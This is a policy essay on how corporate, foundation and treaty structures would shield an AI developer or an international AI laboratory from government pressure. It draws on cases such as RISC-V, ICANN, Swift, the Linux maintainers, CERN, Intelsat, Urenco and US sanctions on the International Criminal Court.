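Suppose a foundation in Zurich holds one special share in a Delaware AI company. The share lets the foundation appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, but carries no right to profits, no veto and no other votes. The company's staff, weights and chips are in the United States. Under its deed, or founding document, the foundation's purpose is to promote the safe development of AI.

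The American government might stop the arrangement before it began. The foundation would be a foreign entity, and the right to appoint most directors would very likely count as control, so CFIUS could review the foundation's acquisition of the share. The exemption for entities mostly owned by US nationals would be hard to use, because a foundation has no owners. The following cases assume CFIUS has allowed the arrangement.

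#### A shareholder demand

Investors might want the company to skip a month of safety tests and release a model before a rival does. They can elect three directors, but they can't remove, without cause, the four the foundation elects, because Delaware law normally leaves that decision to the class of shares that elected them. They also normally can't take away the special share's rights without the foundation's consent.

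If the company refused to recognise the foundation's appointments, the foundation could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to rule on who the lawful directors were. The structure works best in this kind of dispute. The law governing the company would still require the four directors to consider the investors' interests, and the investors could refuse to fund the next model. Employees with shares could also threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI.

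#### An American export order

The Commerce Department now bars the company from giving any foreign person access to the model. The company has to comply, and replacing its directors would not help, because the new ones would face the same criminal penalties. The foundation could urge the company to sue, and could promise to keep directors in office if they spent money on a long case.

Its Swiss seat would make matters worse, because the order would also cover the foundation. The company might need a licence to let the foundation's experts test the model. Any foreign directors could face the same restriction. An American foundation with American staff would avoid this problem.

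The president could go further and use IEEPA to block the foundation from using its share. The four directors would normally stay in office until someone elected successors, but the foundation could no longer replace them. A founder might therefore name an American body to take over the share if this happened, though the government might challenge a transfer made to avoid a freeze.

#### A Swiss court order

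In a dispute over the foundation's management, a Swiss court orders it to replace two of the four directors. The foundation can appeal, but must obey if it loses. If it refuses, the Swiss authorities can remove members of its board or appoint an administrator to act for it.

The administrator could then use the special share to appoint directors. If someone disputed the appointments, the Delaware court would probably apply Swiss law to decide who could act for the foundation, and Delaware law to decide whether the appointments were valid. A Swiss authority could therefore influence most of an American developer's board, although Switzerland had no power over the company before.

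A Swiss court would still have little direct power over the company. If the court ordered the company to hand over its weights, it would have difficulty enforcing the order because the company would have no people or assets in Switzerland. If the court asked the foundation for the weights, the foundation could truthfully answer that it had no copy. But if the foundation did keep a copy in Zurich as protection against the American government, the court could obtain that copy.

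#### A weaker safety policy

If the company's directors vote to drop a rule that outside experts must test each model before release, the foundation cannot block the change because it has no veto. It can replace the four directors it appointed and ask the new ones to restore the rule, but the company may have released a model by then. A veto over changes to the safety policy would let the foundation keep the rule in place.

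The foundation's own board is harder to stop if it supports the change. The company's investors are unlikely to object, and a Swiss foundation has no members who could vote the board out. The Swiss supervisory authority must ensure that a foundation uses its assets for its purpose. Since 2024, founders, donors, creditors, beneficiaries and current or former board members have had an express right to complain to the authority if they have an interest in the foundation following the law and its deed.

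The authority generally checks whether a board has stayed within the law and the deed, and leaves reasonable judgements to the board. "Safe development of AI" is so broad that the board could probably defend either the old rule or the new one. A former director who complained would have a much stronger case if the deed required outside tests before every release. The board could not remove that requirement on its own, because changes to the deed need the authority's approval. But the founder would have had to write a rule that still made sense for future models.

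## Neutral non-profit bodies that run shared technology

Some non-profits run technology that companies in many countries rely on. RISC-V International maintains a standard for computer chips, ICANN coordinates the internet's domain names, and the Linux Foundation supports the Linux operating system. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, is strictly speaking a cooperative company, but its users own and run it for their common benefit.

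All four serve users in rival countries, and governments or politicians have tried to exert pressure through each of them. The results depended less on where the body had its seat than on whether its users needed its continued cooperation.

### RISC-V International

An instruction set is the list of basic commands that software can give a processor. Chip designers often license one from Arm or Intel. RISC-V, which researchers at Berkeley began in 2010, is a free alternative. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says it particularly appeals to Chinese designers who want to rely less on foreign technology.

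RISC-V International is an association that publishes the specifications for the RISC-V standard and licenses its trademark, but it makes no chips. Anyone can use the standard without a fee, although a working processor needs further designs that may cost money.

The association's predecessor, the RISC-V Foundation, was an American non-profit formed in 2015. Its foreign members later worried that US trade restrictions might cut them off, and they had some reason to. In 2019, after the US government put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, the IEEE, an engineering association based in New York, stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. In November 2019 the RISC-V Foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that the foundation's work had faced no restrictions,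 but that members were concerned. The new association was formed in Switzerland in March 2020.

RISC-V International says that the United States had placed no export restrictions on RISC-V before the move, and that the move did not circumvent any. The exclusion for published material applied to the specifications in California just as it does in Switzerland. *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that even the chip controls the US introduced in 2022 did not cover chip architectures. The move therefore reassured members about future rules without changing how existing ones applied.

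The RISC-V association's Swiss address did not stop American politicians from seeking to restrict the technology. In November 2023, 18 members of Congress from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design* (2023) asked how the administration would prevent China from dominating RISC-V. The legislators also raised the possibility of requiring American companies to obtain an export licence before working with Chinese companies on it, according to TRT World's *US lawmakers press Biden for plans on Chinese use of open chip*. Such a rule would apply to American participants, including Qualcomm and Google, wherever the association is based.

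Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at the think tank CSET, called controls on RISC-V "easier said than done", partly because of the move to Switzerland (Export Compliance Daily, *CSET Examines Export Control Challenges of RISC-V Chip Architecture*, 2024). CSET expected other countries to keep developing the standard without the Americans, which would give China the lead. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, also a think tank, said American companies might have to use a US-only version and design expensive chips for two markets (Export Compliance Daily, *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says*, 2024).

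A restriction would still be legally possible. Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who had worked on export controls at the Commerce Department, said in an article in Dawn that governments can regulate open discussion of technology, though they rarely do, and that the existing chip rules might provide a framework. Engineers in a working group may also share unpublished know-how, which export law can cover wherever the group has its seat.

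In April 2024 the department told the legislators that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is reviewing risks of China’s use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*. No rule aimed at RISC-V is known to have followed. The Office of Senator Warner (2025) raised the matter again in a letter to BIS. It acknowledged that BIS had historically read its regulations as not covering most open-source technology, but warned that China's leaders saw open source as a way around American controls.

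Publishing its chip standard probably helped RISC-V International more than moving to Switzerland did. If the association had stayed in the United States, the government might have been able to make it expel its Chinese members. Expelled members would have lost their votes on future versions of the standard, but they could have kept designing chips with the published version.

### ICANN

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the top level of the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses computers use. Its most sensitive task is maintaining the root zone, a small file that lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .ru, and the servers responsible for each. Twelve independent organisations, including ICANN, run the root servers that publish this file.

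ICANN has been a California non-profit since 1998. Until 2016 it managed the root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which authorised each change. The department decided in 2014 to give up this role, on condition that no government or intergovernmental body took it over. The contract ended on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge in Texas rejected four states' request to block the transfer.

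#### The debate over jurisdiction

Companies, technical experts, internet users and governments gained new powers over ICANN at the time of the transfer. Acting together, they can remove its directors and reject its budget. They can enforce these powers in court under California law, which was one of the main arguments for keeping ICANN in the state.

Brazil's government argued that an organisation serving every country, such as ICANN, should not answer to one country's legislature and courts. It wanted ICANN to have immunity from American jurisdiction for its core work. Opponents said immunity would make it harder to hold ICANN to its own rules, and that moving it out of the United States would only replace one country's jurisdiction with another's. An ICANN working group recommended neither immunity nor a move in its 2018 final report, and Brazil formally objected.

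The working group did agree that American sanctions were a problem. ICANN needs a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) for some dealings with people and companies in sanctioned countries, so a business in Iran that wants ICANN's accreditation to sell domain names may need the US government's permission. ICANN had told applicants for new top-level domains that it had obtained such licences before, but that OFAC could refuse one. The working group recommended that ICANN apply for licences on behalf of otherwise qualified applicants, and seek a general licence that would make individual applications unnecessary.

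American courts can also decide who controls a country's domain. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran, Syria and North Korea tried to collect by taking over those countries' top-level domains. In August 2016 the D.C. Circuit refused because a forced transfer could harm the many other people who relied on the domain name system. The US government had supported ICANN, which would have had a weaker case if the government had wanted the transfer.

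California also has some influence. In 2020 the investment firm Ethos Capital needed ICANN's consent to buy the organisation that runs .org. California's attorney general, who supervises the state's charities, wrote to ICANN urging it to refuse and said he would take any action needed to protect the public. ICANN refused about two weeks later, but it gave its own reasons, including the debt the deal would create, so the letter may not have been decisive.

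#### Ukraine's request

Four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (2022), asked ICANN to sanction Russia by revoking its top-level domains (.ru, .рф and .su), helping to cancel the security certificates of websites that used them, and shutting down root servers in Russia. He hoped this would limit Russian propaganda.

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby (2022), expressed sympathy but refused Ukraine's request to cut Russia off. He wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and took steps to keep the internet's operation out of politics, as quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*. Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off* adds that he considered punitive action outside ICANN's mission.

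ICANN could not have met some of the request anyway, because it does not issue security certificates and cannot order other organisations to switch off their root servers. It had more influence over the root zone, but the root server operators would still have had to publish a file without .ru. Russia could then have told its own networks to use an older copy of the file.

ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia, even though Ukraine had public sympathy and many companies were leaving Russia at the time. But Ukraine had no legal power over ICANN, and the United States did not order the disconnection. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how ICANN would respond to a binding American order.

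### Swift

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, now known as Swift, carries the messages in which banks tell each other to make payments. It connects more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories, but does not hold or move money itself. Swift is a Belgian company with about 2,400 shareholders, who elect a board of 25 directors. The central banks of the G10 group of large economies oversee it, led by Belgium's.

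#### The American subpoenas

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began demanding Swift messages for an investigation of terrorist finance. Swift kept copies of its messages at a data centre in the United States, so the Treasury did not need Belgium's help. It served administrative subpoenas, which need no judge's prior approval, on Swift's American arm. It could therefore obtain records even of payments between two European banks.

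The programme became public in 2006 and caused an outcry in Europe. In June 2007 the Treasury promised to use the data only for counterterrorism, to search it only where there was an existing link to terrorism, and to delete it after a set period. It also let the European Commission appoint someone to check that it kept these promises. The promises were unilateral, and the EU had little leverage to demand more while the data was in America.

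Swift announced a new data system the same year. From January 2010, messages within its European zone stayed in its European data centres, including a new one in Switzerland. Swift (2010) said that it wanted more resilience and capacity as well as better data protection, and that anyone seeking this data would have to go through European or Swiss legal procedures.

Jean-Louis Bruguière, the former French judge the Commission had chosen to check the Treasury's promises, warned that the change might seriously weaken the American programme, according to Agence Europe's *Moving SWIFT to Switzerland creates a problem* (2009). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2010) later confirmed that a significant volume of the data the Treasury used to receive was no longer in the United States.

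The Treasury now needed an agreement with the EU. The two sides signed an interim one in November 2009, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 and no data was transferred under it. They then negotiated a second agreement, with rules on access to data, correction and redress, and a stronger procedure for EU reviews. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each American request meets the agreed conditions.

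This agreement took effect on 1 August 2010. Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program* notes that the agreement excludes messages for SEPA, the system for ordinary euro payments, and that the American data centre must still comply with subpoenas for the data it holds.

Moving the data thus gave the EU a say over access that Swift's Belgian seat had not. Swift still had no right to refuse requests under the agreement, which are legally binding on the company. The move worked because a powerful legislature could withhold its consent and the United States wanted European cooperation. A small host state might have had to accept less influence over access.

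#### Disconnecting banks

Swift calls itself neutral, meaning that it does not choose whom to sanction. As a Belgian company, it must still obey decisions of the EU's Council (Banque de France, 2022). In March 2012 an EU regulation required it to disconnect Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions. Swift (2012) called this an "extraordinary and unprecedented step". It reconnected many of the banks in 2016, after the EU lifted its sanctions on them.

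American and European policy diverged in 2018, when President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. His administration told Swift to comply with renewed American sanctions or risk being sanctioned itself. The EU tried to bar Swift from complying with a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to follow certain American measures. Swift still suspended some Iranian banks on 5 November, the day the main American sanctions returned, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018).

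Swift said it had acted to protect the stability of the global financial system. The American threat is the most likely explanation for the timing. It would also explain the concern about stability, since American sanctions on Swift could have disrupted payments everywhere. Although Swift's home government could write the law that bound it, a foreign government could do more damage to its business.

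The two governments agreed about Russia, and on 12 March 2022 Swift disconnected seven Russian banks under an EU regulation, while still describing itself as a "politically neutral cooperative" (Swift (2022)). According to the European Commission's *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia* (2026), more than 100 Russian banks are now under bans that include the use of financial messaging services.

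Disconnection from Swift can sometimes be evaded. Rzeczpospolita's *Setki firm-słupów i miliardy dolarów. Tak Rosja miała obchodzić sankcje* relays a Financial Times investigation of A7, a Russian cryptocurrency company whose network of nearly 200 shell companies used false documents to make transactions worth $6.9 billion through Swift. The network still needed accounts at other countries' banks, and could lose them if those banks discovered who was behind the payments. Russia and China have their own messaging systems, but these work only between member banks, and they have far fewer members than Swift.

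### The Linux maintainers

Linux is software that anyone may copy and change under an open licence. Its core, the kernel, runs most of the world's servers and every Android phone. Experienced developers called maintainers look after particular parts of the kernel and review proposed changes. The Linux Foundation, an American non-profit, employs the kernel's creator, Linus Torvalds, and some other leading developers.

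In October 2024 one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, removed about a dozen people with apparent Russian connections from the official list of maintainers. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that they could return if they provided enough documentation. Torvalds defended the decision and said he would not reverse it. The project had given the developers no public warning or detailed explanation, and many contributors objected to how it had treated them.

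James Bottomley, another senior developer, then explained the legal advice that anyone whose employer was on the US sanctions list, or was owned by a company on it, could not remain a maintainer. The first announcement had not made clear that the aim was to exclude people with certain employers, not every Russian.

The main difficulty was sanctions rather than export law, because the kernel's code is public. Sanctions restrict providing services to listed companies and dealing with them in other ways, which could include reviewing code together. In January 2025 the foundation issued guidance warning developers about two-way collaboration with sanctioned parties, even on open-source projects.

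The developers who lost their positions could still download the kernel, change it and publish their own version, but they no longer had a formal say in the version everybody else uses. That was a real loss for those who had spent years maintaining a driver, although their employers could keep using Linux.

The case also matters for RISC-V International, which receives operational and strategic support from the Linux Foundation. If American sanctions covered a member of RISC-V International, foundation staff might have to stop working with that member, and the association's Swiss seat would not exempt them.

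### Published standards and scarce assets

The table compares the four bodies and adds what a user can still do without the body's cooperation.

| Body | What it controls | Main law that binds it | Who tried to use it | What happened | What a user can do if cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-V International | A published chip standard and its trademark | Swiss law, with US law on American members and staff | US legislators, against China | No known restriction on the standard | Keep using the standard, without a say in its future |
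| ICANN | The root zone of the domain name system | California and US federal law | Ukraine, against Russia | ICANN refused | Run a separate root, which other networks may not recognise |
| Swift | A messaging network and its data | Belgian and EU law, with US law on its American operations | The US and the EU, against terrorist groups, Iran and Russia | Swift handed over data and disconnected banks | Use intermediaries or a smaller network |
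| Linux Foundation | The official development of public code | US law | The US, through general sanctions on Russia | The project removed maintainers | Copy the code and develop it separately |

Any number of people can use a published standard without using it up. Once a company has a copy, it needs nothing more from the publisher, so a government has no supply to interrupt. The body that maintains the standard can remain neutral because it rarely has to decide who may use it.

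Customers of a closed AI model, by contrast, never receive the weights, so they can use it only while the developer is willing and legally free to provide it. Access can end within hours, as it did when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 after the June 2026 order. The model also needs a large data centre, which the host state can seize or cut off from power.

If a developer gave its closed model to an association in Geneva with members from 40 countries, the association would have to check its customers against Swiss sanctions. It could also receive contradictory demands from Washington and Brussels, as Swift did in 2018, and it would be vulnerable to US pressure through its American members, as Libra was. It would be in a weaker position than Swift, because banks worldwide would suffer if Swift closed, whereas most customers of one AI model could switch to another. CERN, the European physics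 laboratory, also owns scarce equipment, but states created it by treaty and gave it legal protections that a private association lacks.

A neutral body can more easily take over the parts of AI that become more useful when published, such as file formats, safety tests and rules for connecting models to other software. In December 2025 Anthropic gave its Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, to a new fund under the Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed their own projects. A developer in Shanghai or Paris could keep using the protocol if the US government restricted access to Claude. But Anthropic kept Claude's weights, and giving away the protocol did not make access to Claude any more secure.

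#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has posted for anyone to download. Existing copies are about as hard to recall as a published standard. A government can order a website to remove the files or ban their use in its own territory, but it cannot reach every copy abroad. Published weights are also largely outside American export law.

Running the model is another matter. Kimi K2, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about one trillion parameters, or individual weights. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 gigabytes. A chip with 192 gigabytes of memory can hold less than a fifth of that:

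1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2

So it takes at least six such chips to hold the weights, not counting working memory. A university or medium-sized company could afford to buy or rent them. Serving millions of users would require many more, and the state could restrict those chips or the data centre that housed them. Smaller models are less capable, but they can run on a laptop, which makes them much harder to control.

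The licence can restore some of the developer's control. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. Meta did not license Llama 4 to companies with their principal place of business in the EU, although people there could still use other companies' products built on the model. A developer that relied on Llama 4 and moved its headquarters from London to Dublin could therefore have lost its right to work with the model directly.

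Open weights differ most from a published standard when users want the next version. Volunteers and companies can extend RISC-V by writing new specifications, and the excluded Linux developers could keep improving their copy of the kernel. Users of an open-weight model can adapt it, but they usually lack the original training data and the computing power to build a successor at the frontier. If the developer stops publishing, or a government cuts off the developer's supply of chips, users keep a working model that gradually falls behind newer ones.

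## Treaty organisations and proposals for an international AI laboratory

A private association in Geneva has to obey Swiss courts and officials like any other Swiss body. States can give an organisation more independence by creating it through a treaty and promising not to let their own courts and police interfere with it. But these promises bind only the states that make them, and they don't oblige companies to sell the organisation chips, software or banking services. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has had serious difficulties for this reason since 2025.

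### What a treaty adds

A treaty organisation has its own legal personality. It can own property, employ people and sign contracts without registering as a company or association in any country. Its founding treaty sets out who the members are, what they pay, how they vote and how they can leave. No national parliament can amend the treaty alone, whereas the Swiss parliament can change the law on Swiss foundations and Delaware's legislature can change the law on Delaware companies.

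The organisation normally also signs an agreement with its host state. Typically, the police may not enter the premises without the organisation's consent, and nobody may search or seize its archives. Older agreements were mostly written with paper records in mind, so the members of an AI laboratory should state expressly that its archives include model weights.

Immunity from suit prevents national courts from hearing claims against a treaty organisation, and a related immunity protects its assets from seizure. Staff usually have immunity only for what they do in their jobs. A Swiss court can replace the people who run a Zurich foundation, but not those who run a treaty organisation in Geneva.

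Immunity can also leave injured people without a remedy. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights allowed Germany to uphold the European Space Agency's immunity against two workers, partly because they had other reasonable ways to pursue their claims. An AI laboratory would need a tribunal or compulsory arbitration for its staff and for anyone its models harmed. Immunity could hinder regulators too. If the laboratory sold its models in Europe, the European Commission might struggle to fine it under the AI Act unless the treaty allowed such fines.

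### Where immunity stops

American courts long treated the immunity of international organisations as almost absolute. The Supreme Court changed this in February 2019 in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen sued the IFC in Washington over pollution from the plant.

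A 1945 US statute gives certain international organisations the "same immunity" from suit as foreign governments. The International Finance Corporation argued that this meant the almost complete immunity governments had in 1945. *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (Kim, 2019) reports that the Court rejected this argument by seven votes to one. It held that these organisations have only the immunity governments have today, which generally doesn't cover commercial activity with a sufficient connection to the United States. *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (Perkins and Pei, 2019) describes the ruling as reversing decades of precedent.

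The law firm Freshfields (2019) notes that the ruling does not affect immunities in an organisation's own charter, so bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund may remain largely immune. The Court also suggested that some development loans might not count as commercial. The farmers eventually lost because the conduct their case was based on had taken place in India.

An AI laboratory that sold subscriptions to American companies would have a much weaker argument that its business was not commercial. To make it immune from customers' lawsuits in the United States, its members would need to write that immunity into the treaty, and the United States would have to join. The 1945 statute is a poor substitute, because it covers only organisations in which the United States takes part and lets the president withdraw their immunity.

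An organisation can also waive its immunity. Lenders and suppliers often ask for a waiver in their contracts so that they can sue over unpaid bills. A laboratory that rented billions of dollars' worth of computers would probably have to agree at least to arbitration. Its members could decide in advance that it may waive immunity over payments but never over access to the weights.

Even a friendly host state controls the electricity and visas that an international organisation needs. In 2022, during Europe's energy crisis, CERN stopped its accelerators two weeks early to help France save electricity. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. The UN General Assembly responded by moving its debate from New York to Geneva, but an AI laboratory could not move a data centre as easily.

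### CERN

CERN is the usual model for sharing the cost of scientific equipment. Twelve states founded it in 1954, and it had 25 members by 2025. Members pay in line with their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. Important spending decisions need a two-thirds majority. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) says that member states commit to funding CERN for at least seven years, which lets it plan machines that take much longer than one government's term to build.

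CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Open results give members less reason to fight over control, because a country that loses a vote can still read the research. A frontier AI laboratory could not adopt the publication rule in full if its models could carry out cyberattacks.

CERN is not entirely politically neutral. Russia was never a member, but it was an observer and its scientists worked on many experiments. The council suspended Russia's observer status after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later decided not to renew its cooperation agreement with Russia, which expired on 30 November 2024. This affected roughly 500 specialists at Russian institutes, although those who found posts at institutions elsewhere could continue. CERN also kept a separate agreement with an international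 research institute near Moscow, despite Ukrainian objections.

CERN's own members made the decision, not a Swiss court or an American sanctions office, and immunity gives no protection against such a vote. Researchers whose government is in dispute with most of the members can lose access even when the treaty works as intended.

### Intelsat

Intelsat is a more commercial precedent. Eleven countries set it up in 1964 to build and run a global system of communications satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its investment, and the United States began with about 61%. An American company, Comsat, cast the US votes and also managed the system.

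Important decisions needed the support of members other than the United States with at least 12.5% of the votes, so the United States could block such a decision but not make it alone. Other countries accepted this partly because the first agreement was temporary. Under the permanent agreements, in force from 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the board of governors, whatever its investment. An international staff later took over management from Comsat.

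Members also had to consult Intelsat before setting up international satellite systems that might do it significant economic harm, a much weaker restriction than a ban on competitors. In 1984 President Reagan declared that separate systems were in the American national interest, and private rivals followed. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, leaving a small intergovernmental body to monitor its public-service obligations.

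Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a closer match for AGI than CERN or the wartime Manhattan Project, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes. The comparison works well for funding and voting but is weaker on the need for partners. The United States needed partners for Intelsat from the start, because an American satellite could not carry a telephone call to France without a French ground station. An American AI company can sell to foreign customers without their governments' help.

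### Urenco

Urenco enriches uranium, which can fuel power stations or, if enriched further, be used in bombs. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 to develop enrichment centrifuges together. Urenco is an ordinary commercial company, not an international organisation with immunity. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the sensitive parts of its work, such as safeguards, secrecy and the transfer of technology to other countries. The British and Dutch states each own a third of the company, and two German energy companies share the rest.

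This arrangement lets the company handle customers and engineering while governments can veto the spread of the technology. Before Urenco built a plant in New Mexico, the United States and the three European governments signed a treaty on protecting its secrets. The centrifuges arrive sealed, and the plant's American operators do not learn how to make them. The nearest AI equivalent is selling a model's outputs without handing over its weights.

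Joint government oversight did not prevent one of the most damaging leaks of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the project from 1972 to 1975. He visited the Almelo plant and helped translate documents about advanced centrifuges, although he lacked the required clearance. He took designs and information about suppliers back to Pakistan, which used them for its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

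Pakistan needed years to build working centrifuges from stolen Urenco designs, but someone who stole model weights could run the model as soon as they had enough chips. An international AI laboratory would therefore need tighter control over its contractors than Urenco had, and a larger membership would give it more contractors to watch.

### Sanctions on the International Criminal Court

The ICC is the clearest recent test of whether legal immunity protects an organisation that relies on another state's suppliers. It tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide and aggression. Its 125 members, which do not include the United States, have agreed to respect its immunity, and a separate agreement protects its premises and archives in The Hague.

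The American government rejects the International Criminal Court's authority over citizens of countries that have not joined. The court claims authority over crimes on its members' territory, whoever commits them. It has issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. It also opened an investigation in Afghanistan that covered American personnel, but later gave the American part lower priority. According to DW's *Why the US is going after the International Criminal Court* (2026), no case against a US citizen was pending in August 2026.

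#### From individuals to the whole court

In February 2025 President Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan. By early October 2026 the US government had sanctioned 17 people under the programme, according to National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself*. On 9 October it sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the aim was to cripple the court's "ability to operate against us", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (2026).

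American companies can now deal with the court only under a licence or exemption. The broadest licence covers salaries, rent, members' contributions and most other routine business, but it expires on 7 April 2027. A separate licence for telecommunications, cloud storage and business software has no end date, so on paper the court's banking is in more immediate danger than its software. Neither licence covers services to the judges and prosecutors whom the US has sanctioned individually, and the US government can withdraw both.

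Companies outside the United States can break the rules too, by sending a payment through an American bank, and the US government can sanction them for giving the court material support. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), expects many to leave even where the law does not require it.

#### Banking and software

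The documented effects on individuals are severe. Khan's bank closed his accounts. An Associated Press report in Newsday said the Canadian judge Kimberly Prost immediately lost the use of her credit cards and Amazon's Alexa stopped responding to her. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, described the same experience with her cards in *Living with US sanctions means living in constant uncertainty*.

Khan lost his official email account because of the sanctions, but it is unclear who decided to turn it off. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft cancelled the address. Microsoft confirmed that he had lost access to its services but said that it had never stopped or suspended services to the court. Hugh Milward, one of its directors, later told a British parliamentary committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company then asked Parliament to correct that evidence,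 according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

The International Criminal Court began to replace its American suppliers before the sanctions reached it as an institution. Its registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, said it had spent six months moving away from American technology suppliers and 20 months protecting its finances from the dollar, according to Європейська правда's *У МКС закликали Єврокомісію відповісти на санкції США проти суду* (2026), which relays a Politico interview. The number of banks it works with fell from dozens to a few. It also made new health insurance arrangements, according to Financial Express' *US imposes fresh sanctions on ICC* (2026), citing Reuters.

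The court has replaced Microsoft Office with a German open-source package, but specialist systems are harder to change. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose cloud software helps prosecutors store and analyse evidence. Sexton cites an unnamed court official's estimate that over 90% of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on American companies at the start of 2025. No independent count supports the figure, and the court has changed suppliers since.

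#### What the members can do

Eight governments, including those of Britain, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, objected jointly to the October sanctions. The EU could extend its blocking statute to cover the sanctions, which would forbid European companies to comply with them. *The Clock Is Ticking* (Reboul, 2026) urges the European Commission to do this before the main licence expires. Sexton doubts that it would work, because most companies would rather pay an EU fine than lose access to the American financial system. Swift's suspension of Iranian banks in 2018, despite the same statute, supports his view.

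The Commission has so far preferred talks with Washington. In November the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called it "challenging" to find a way to maintain the court's international payments, according to The Hague Insider's *The Hague races to secure ICC payments as US sanctions deadline looms* (2026). In December two human rights groups proposed that the court open an account at the European Central Bank, whose statute allows it to deal with international organisations (Common Dreams' *Human Rights Groups Demand EU Protect ICC From ‘Financial Strangulation’ by Trump*). Such an account looks more promising than the blocking statute, because the central bank is less exposed to American pressure than a commercial bank. The court would still need to pay people whose own banks might refuse the money.

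The court's immunity was almost irrelevant because the United States gave orders to American companies and frightened foreign ones, rather than suing the court or searching its offices. No host-state agreement prevents that. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) explains that a lawsuit the organisation and three other groups filed in August 2026 might still overturn the sanctions programme. However, the lawsuit depends on American law.

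The sanctions have not yet had their full effect, and the court has continued to work. An AI laboratory would find it harder to keep working under sanctions. It would have to make far larger payments than the court, which spends only about €200 million a year. Judges can also write their decisions with different software, but a laboratory could not replace its chips with an open-source alternative.

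### Three designs for an international AI laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues propose a European "CERN for AI" that would build trustworthy general-purpose models. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes an "Intelsat for AGI" under mainly American control. The proposal is unusually concrete, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

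| | CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | EU and associated European states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founders, and partial membership for others | Nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Others, including China, could join |
| Votes | National representatives, partly weighted by investment, with a supermajority for major decisions | Weighted by investment, with 52% for the US. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and of the founders |
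| Model weights | Public if the risk is low, under licence to vetted companies if it is higher, and inside the laboratory if it is extreme | Encrypted, with parts in each founding country. Two thirds of the founders must agree to decrypt them |
| Chips | A central site and several computing hubs, with about €25 billion for data centres in the first three years | Half in the US and half in other founding countries, with a shutdown switch for every founder |
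| Security | In-house teams and restricted access for sensitive research | Very strong protection against theft by states, and a ban on unapproved outside training above 10^27 operations |

#### The European laboratory

Petropoulos and colleagues would prefer to set up their CERN for AI as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body under EU law, rather than as a treaty organisation like CERN itself. They argue that a treaty organisation would take too long to set up, and note that EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, began work as a Joint Undertaking ten months after it was proposed. The choice makes sense for speed, but it would base the laboratory on EU law and give its non-European members less protection than a treaty of their own would.

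A serious objection is that the laboratory would be too small. The proposed budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years would pay for only about a year of the computing Anthropic has agreed to rent from SpaceX's AI business. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that success doesn't depend only on money, and cite DeepSeek, which achieved strong results with relatively few resources. They also expect the laboratory to concentrate on making AI reliable, where research might achieve more than size alone.

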